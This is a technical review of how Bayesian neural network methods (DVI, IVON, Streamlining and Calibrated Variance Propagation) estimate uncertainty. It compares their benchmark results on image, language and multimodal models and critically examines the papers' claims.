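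| Dataset | Log-likelihood, DVI | Log-likelihood, sampling | RMSE, DVI | RMSE, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.56 | −2.72 | 3.70 | 3.44 |
| Concrete | −3.10 | −3.23 | 5.89 | 5.90 |
| Energy | −1.23 | −1.54 | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| Kin8nm | 1.28 | 1.24 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| Naval | 6.72 | 4.55 | 0.0021 | 0.0027 |
| Power plant | −2.79 | −2.82 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| Wine | −0.94 | −0.96 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
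| Yacht | −0.52 | −2.36 | 1.59 | 2.16 |

Sampling and DVI each have the lower RMSE on four datasets. On energy, sampling's RMSE is little more than half of DVI's (1.13 against 1.97), yet DVI has the better log-likelihood (−1.23 against −1.54). The rule for a constant variance helps explain this. It gives a best possible log-likelihood of −1.54 at sampling's RMSE, which is exactly what sampling scored, and −2.10 at DVI's RMSE, which is well below DVI's actual score. DVI evidently learned which inputs had large errors, while the sampled network gained nothing from being able to predict its own noise.

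The 2026 baseline was probably poorly trained, because sampled networks can learn variable noise. Those of Wu and colleagues did better with a single hidden layer, scoring −1.03 on energy and −0.68 on yacht. DVI's lead of 1.84 on yacht therefore overstates the benefit of avoiding samples.

The choice of score also changes the ranking among the paper's eight methods. By log-likelihood, dDVI has an average rank of 2.75, DVI 4.13, Monte Carlo dropout 4.63 and Bayes by Backprop 6.63. By RMSE, Monte Carlo dropout ranks first of these four at 2.75, followed by dDVI at 4.38, Bayes by Backprop at 5.25 and DVI at 6.25.

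DVI no longer trailed sampling by a wide margin when the same paper trained small image classifiers on features from a frozen network. On CIFAR-10, DVI and the sampling method, Bayes by Backprop, both reached 96.1 per cent accuracy, with log-likelihoods of −0.159 and −0.160. On CIFAR-100 their accuracies were 81.3 and 81.2 per cent, but Bayes by Backprop had the better log-likelihood, −0.81 against −0.85. Because the features were already learned, the methods had much less room to differ than when Haußmann and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch.

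## Do the methods work on deep modern networks?

The image classifiers in the 2019 comparison had four layers of weights. Current networks have dozens, along with components that were absent from the networks DVI and VBP were developed on. In recent work on large networks, researchers train by sampling rather than with DVI or VBP, and use propagation formulas only at prediction time.

### Training by sampling

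Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, fitted mean-field Gaussian posteriors to networks with up to 773 million weights. They replaced Adam, the standard optimiser for such networks, with one called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one set of weights θ from q and compute the average gradient over the batch.
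2. Multiply each weight's gradient by (θ − m)/σ², where m and σ² are that weight's current mean and variance. This gives a rough estimate of how sharply the loss curves in that weight.
3. Update running averages g of the gradient and h of the curvature, with a small correction that prevents negative variances.
4. Subtract (g + δm)/(h + δ), times the learning rate, from m. The constant δ is the weight decay and takes the place of the prior.
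5. Set σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ)), where λ is usually the number of training examples.

The estimate in step 2 works because a loss that curves upwards has a larger gradient above the mean than below it. On average, the product in that step equals the second derivative. In the one-weight example, the average curvature per measurement is 56/3, the prior corresponds to δ = 1/3, and λ = 3. The final step gives σ² = 1/57, the exact posterior variance.

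IVON draws one set of weights per batch, like Bayes by Backprop, so it still has the shared noise that local reparameterisation was invented to avoid. When training runs on several processors, each can draw its own weights, which reduces that noise. IVON needs no changes to the network's layers, whereas local reparameterisation replaces the weighted sum in every layer.

The starting value of h matters because it sets the initial noise. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 92.7 per cent accuracy when h started at 0.5 but stayed at chance level when h started at 0.001.

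Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computational requirements as "nearly identical" to Adam's. That is true of the small CIFAR-10 network, which took 0.38 hours to train with either. But IVON took 19 to 23 per cent longer to train the language model GPT-2 than AdamW, a common version of Adam. The largest GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON, compared with 13.0 with AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per token (a word or part of one), so IVON's NLL per token was about 0.03 lower.

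On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 50-layer network called ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 6.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6% | 0.917 | 3.8% |
| IVON, mean network | 77.3% | 0.884 | 3.5% |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 2.2% |

The mean network alone achieves most of the gain in accuracy and NLL, so most of the gain comes from training with noisy weights. Averaging over samples adds little here, but it mattered much more for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. The mean network's NLL was 1.28, worse than the 1.08 of ordinary gradient descent, and averaging over 64 samples lowered it to 0.91.

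### The cost of prediction

Sampling adds little computation to training because each step needs only one sample. Prediction needs many samples, and averaging over too few can be worse than not sampling at all. For GPT-2, averaged predictions were better than the mean network's only with more than eight samples. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, an image model's scores levelled off at about 50 samples. Predicting with that many took 208 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for an ordinary pass.

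Propagation could avoid this problem, since it needs only the finished posterior and a rule for each type of layer. Such rules already exist for weighted sums and activation functions, but they are harder to find for the other parts of a modern network.

### Normalisation layers

Most deep networks regularly rescale their activations. *Layer normalisation* takes the D activations in a layer, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation s across the layer. A learned scale and shift usually follow. The division is hard to handle because s depends on the activations and is therefore random too.

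Streamlining, the method in the paper of that name, calculates s from the mean activations alone. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, published in June 2026, uses the expected value of s² instead. If the activations have means μ and an average variance v̄, this is

$$\mathbb E[s^2]=s^2(\mu)+\Big(1-\frac1D\Big)\bar v .$$

Suppose the means have a variance of 1 across a wide layer, and the random weights give every activation a variance of 1. Streamlining divides by 1 and the newer rule by √2. If we ignore the learned scale and shift, normalisation makes the average squared activation 1 in every sampled network, so the squared means and the variances must also add up to 1 on average. The newer rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while Streamlining gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible.

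The paper's experiment with artificial activations used an average variance of 2.5, at which Streamlining overestimates the variance by a factor of 3.5, by the same calculation. The main text says that Streamlining underestimates the variance, but the appendix agrees with the calculation that it overestimates it.

Haußmann and colleagues ruled out batch normalisation for VBP. Shen and colleagues found that IVON, which trains by sampling, also does not work well with it, but they could not explain why.

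### Skip connections and attention

At a skip connection, both methods add the variances of a block's input x and its output as if the two were independent. If x has variance 1 and the block computes 0.5x, the sum is 1.5x, with a variance of 2.25. If the block computes −0.5x, the sum is 0.5x, with a variance of 0.25. Adding the variances gives 1.25 in both cases. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* calls the independence assumption potentially harmful. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* gives exact formulas for the missing covariance, but only for simple blocks.

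*Attention* is the central operation of transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models. A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, which in an image model are small patches of the image. For each token, an attention layer computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares every query with every key, uses a softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with these weights. The comparison multiplies two random quantities that depend on the same inputs, and the softmax has no exact moment formulas.

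Both methods therefore calculate the attention weights from the means and treat them as fixed. Only the values carry uncertainty. If a token gives weight A_t to token t, whose value has variance v_t, the output variance is

$$\sum_t A_t^2\,v_t .$$

This formula treats the tokens' values as independent, but the same random matrix produces them all. The transformer ViT-Base, for example, divides an image into 196 patches and turns each into a token. If the patches are identical and attention spreads evenly over them, averaging their values leaves the variance unchanged, while the formula divides it by 196. Real patches differ, so the error should usually be smaller.

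### Why full covariances do not fit

Tracking these dependencies would require covariances. One layer of ViT-Base has 196 tokens with 768 activations each, or 150,528 activations in total. For one image, storing their variances in the usual four-byte format takes 0.6 megabytes. Storing the covariances within each token would take about 460 megabytes. Including the covariances between tokens would raise this to about 91 gigabytes, which makes full DVI infeasible.

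Dropping the covariances may do little harm, at least near the output. When Streamlining dropped the covariances between the entries of each value vector in an attention layer, the NLL on CIFAR-100 went from 0.451 to 0.450 and the running time fell from 14.7 to 4.4 milliseconds. But only the last two of the transformer's blocks had random weights, so errors had few layers in which to build up.

### Streamlining: VBP's rule in a transformer

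*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* replaces every activation function with its tangent at the mean of its input. For a ReLU, this is VBP's rule with a gate that is either 0 or 1, so the propagated means equal the activations of the network run with its mean weights. A single factor, fitted on held-out data, rescales the final variance.

The paper tests this with posteriors from IVON and from the *Laplace approximation*, which takes an ordinary trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights that is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. With an IVON posterior for the last two attention layers of ViT-Base, Streamlining had a lower NLL than using 50 samples on all five image datasets. On CIFAR-100, its NLL was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for sampling.

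This comparison favours Streamlining because the sampled predictions received no fitted factor. In the later CIFAR-100 comparison, ordinary temperature scaling of the mean network scored 0.47 and Streamlining scored 0.48. Much of Streamlining's advantage over sampling may therefore come from the calibration.

The paper says that Streamlining "systematically outperforms sampling" on GPT-2, but the reported scores do not support this. GPT-2 chose between two answers in each of three language tasks. Streamlining had a worse NLL than sampling on two of them, including paraphrase recognition, where its accuracy was 41.6 per cent, against 66.5 for sampling. On the third, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its accuracy was 50.0 per cent and its NLL 0.694, no better than chance.

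The paper also compared its tangents with DVI's exact moments on four small image datasets. The tangents gave higher accuracy and a lower NLL on all four. On MNIST, the NLL was 0.095 with tangents and 0.867 with exact moments. VBP also outperformed DVI in 2019, but here the posterior came from the Laplace approximation, applied to a network trained without noise in its weights. Exact moments shift the means of such a network, which is the problem Petersen and colleagues reported. Sampling shifts them too. When the Laplace posterior covered ViT-Base's fully connected layers instead of its attention layers, the NLL on CIFAR-100 was 1.04 with sampling and 0.48 with Streamlining.

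### Calibrated Variance Propagation: DVI's rule in a transformer

Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), the method in the June 2026 paper, keeps Streamlining's treatment of attention and skip connections but returns to exact moments for activation functions. For the GELU, which many transformers use, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.28 and variance 0.35. The tangent approximation gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25.

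In CVP, the variance therefore affects the mean at every activation function and normalisation layer, as in DVI. The choice between DVI's and VBP's treatments of the ReLU thus arises again in larger networks, but here both rules use the same trained weights.

CVP also multiplies the variance by a factor before most of these layers. The developers fit these factors by minimising the NLL on held-out data with the rest of the network frozen. Ignoring covariances causes errors that build up with depth, and the factors can offset some of them.

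The table compares the methods on networks trained entirely with IVON. Coverage is the share of images on which the model can make predictions with an error rate of at most 1 per cent. Time is relative to one sampled pass.

| Network and method | Time | Accuracy | Coverage | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-Base, CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Mean network | 0.9 | 87.2% | 52.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean network, temperature-scaled | 0.9 | 87.2% | 51.9% | 0.47 |
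| 4 samples | 4.0 | 87.5% | 56.0% | 0.46 |
| Streamlining | 2.3 | 87.2% | 51.3% | 0.48 |
| CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 56.9% | 0.42 |
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | | | | |
| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2% | 23.7% | 0.89 |
| Mean network, temperature-scaled | 1.0 | 77.2% | 23.5% | 0.88 |
| 4 samples | 4.0 | 76.9% | 23.0% | 0.89 |
| Streamlining | 2.6 | 77.2% | 23.3% | 0.88 |
| CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 23.8% | 0.86 |

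CVP has the best score in every column except time. On CIFAR-100, its lead in NLL is clear, but its lead in coverage over four samples is within the standard errors. On ImageNet, CVP and the mean network have practically the same coverage.

The paper also tests transformers that combine images and text. In VQAv2, the model answers questions about a photograph, and in NLVR2 it decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. This table shows coverage with at most 0.5 per cent errors:

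| Model and task | Mean network | 4 samples | Streamlining | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3, VQAv2 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 17.3% |
| BEiT-3, NLVR2 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 10.8% |

Streamlining hardly improves on the mean network here. CVP clearly beats four samples only in the first row, since the other two gaps are no larger than the standard errors. Sampling was better calibrated on both VQAv2 models. On ViLT, for example, its calibration error was 2.1 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for CVP.

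These posteriors also differ from the standard ones. Shen and colleagues mostly set λ to about the size of the training set, but the CVP experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, used a λ of 5 million. At a given curvature, this makes each weight's standard deviation about a tenth of its value under the usual setting. The developers chose such settings for good selective prediction, so the scores are weak evidence of how closely the variances match a true posterior.

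### How many samples does one pass replace?

The tables in the CVP paper stop at four samples, but they allow a rough estimate of the NLL with more. The excess NLL from using few samples should be roughly inversely proportional to their number, so going from two samples to four should halve it. On CIFAR-100, this step lowers the NLL from 0.49 to 0.46, so an excess of about 0.03 should remain, which suggests a limit of about 0.43.

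| Network and data | 2 samples | 4 samples | Estimated limit | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| BEiT-3, NLVR2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| BEiT-3, VQAv2 | 2.74 | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 3.13 | 3.07 | 3.01 | 3.02 |

The VQAv2 rows use a related loss summed over possible answers. Rounding alone can shift each estimate by about 0.015. The ImageNet estimate can be checked independently, because the CVP experiments reused the networks of Shen and colleagues, who had measured 0.869 with 64 samples.

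By these estimates, sampling on VQAv2 would need about 6 draws to match CVP's NLL for BEiT-3 and about 24 for ViLT. In the other four cases, even unlimited draws would do slightly worse than CVP, though by little more than the rounding error. One CVP pass, which takes two to three times as much compute as an ordinary pass, therefore does about as well in NLL as a large number of samples.

The sampled predictions were again left uncalibrated, which may explain why CVP appears to beat the limit. On NLVR2, temperature scaling alone lowers the mean network's NLL from 0.41 to 0.36, the same as CVP's. A fairer test would fit a temperature to the average of about 50 samples.

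### What the calibration contributes

The paper also removed parts of CVP one at a time and averaged the results over all six benchmarks:

| Version | Coverage at 1% risk | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CVP | 28.7% | 1.33 | 2.2% |
| Streamlining's normalisation rule | 26.0% | 1.35 | 2.1% |
| Tangents for activation functions | 28.2% | 1.37 | 3.5% |
| One factor at the output | 26.4% | 1.35 | 2.2% |
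| No fitted factors | 27.3% | 1.36 | 4.1% |
| Streamlining | 25.7% | 1.35 | 2.8% |

The normalisation rule matters most for coverage, and exact activation moments matter most for NLL. Full CVP's average coverage is 29.2 per cent in the main results rather than 28.7, so coverage differences of half a point mean little.

Without fitted factors, CVP scores about the same as four samples, which average 27.4 per cent coverage and an NLL of 1.36. The propagation rules therefore help even without calibration, but much of CVP's lead over sampling comes from calibration. Adding factors throughout the network to Streamlining raised its coverage only to 26.8 per cent, so calibration needs good propagation rules to be effective.

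Some of the fitted factors are extreme. The factor applied to the final outputs was above 100 for NLVR2 and below 0.1 for BEiT-3 on VQAv2. Changes this large turn the variance from an estimate of how much sampled networks would disagree into a score tuned for prediction. The factors also depend on the held-out data, and the experiments don't test whether they still work for unfamiliar inputs.

All the CVP experiments are classification or question answering with a fixed set of answers. In Streamlining's experiments, GPT-2 also had only two answers to choose from. Neither paper tests propagation during text generation, where each uncertain token becomes part of the next input.

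### Ensembles

An *ensemble* trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Shen and colleagues compared ensembles of five with other methods, using a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.86% | 0.288 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 92.71% | 0.219 |
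| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 93.57% | 0.198 |
| Ensemble of five IVON posteriors | 94.37% | 0.179 |

The ordinary ensemble beats a single IVON posterior and needs only five passes per prediction, but it requires five times as much training. Combining the two gives the best result. A Gaussian posterior describes the region around one solution, while an ensemble includes several solutions that may be far apart.

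An earlier version of IVON, also with five posteriors, won both tracks of a 2021 competition. The organisers scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which took hundreds of specialised processors to compute. This score measures the quality of the approximation more directly than test log-likelihood does, but the result applies to the ensemble rather than to a single mean-field posterior.

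Neither the Streamlining paper nor the CVP paper includes an ensemble, so it is unknown whether CVP would beat an ensemble of five ordinary networks or how well it would work on each member of an IVON ensemble.

Ensembles can use less computation by sharing most of their weights. Klein used one common network with several parallel final layers and added a term to the training objective that pushes their predictions apart. This ensemble had the fastest inference on embedded processors of all the methods in Klein's thesis, including single-pass propagation.

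### Variational dropout as a pruning method

Variational dropout was applied to large networks mainly to remove weights. In 2019, Trevor Gale, Erich Elsen and Sara Hooker tested Molchanov and colleagues' method on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and on a transformer that translated English into German. They compared it with *magnitude pruning*, which deletes the weights closest to zero. The complex methods that had compressed small networks well gave inconsistent results at this scale, and magnitude pruning did as well or better.

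The IVON, Streamlining and CVP papers do not test variational dropout as a source of uncertainty. But IVON still fits the same kind of posterior as VarOut and differs only in how it draws the noise. Pruning may also return, since the CVP paper suggests removing some of the weights' variances to bring the compute needed for propagation closer to that of an ordinary pass.
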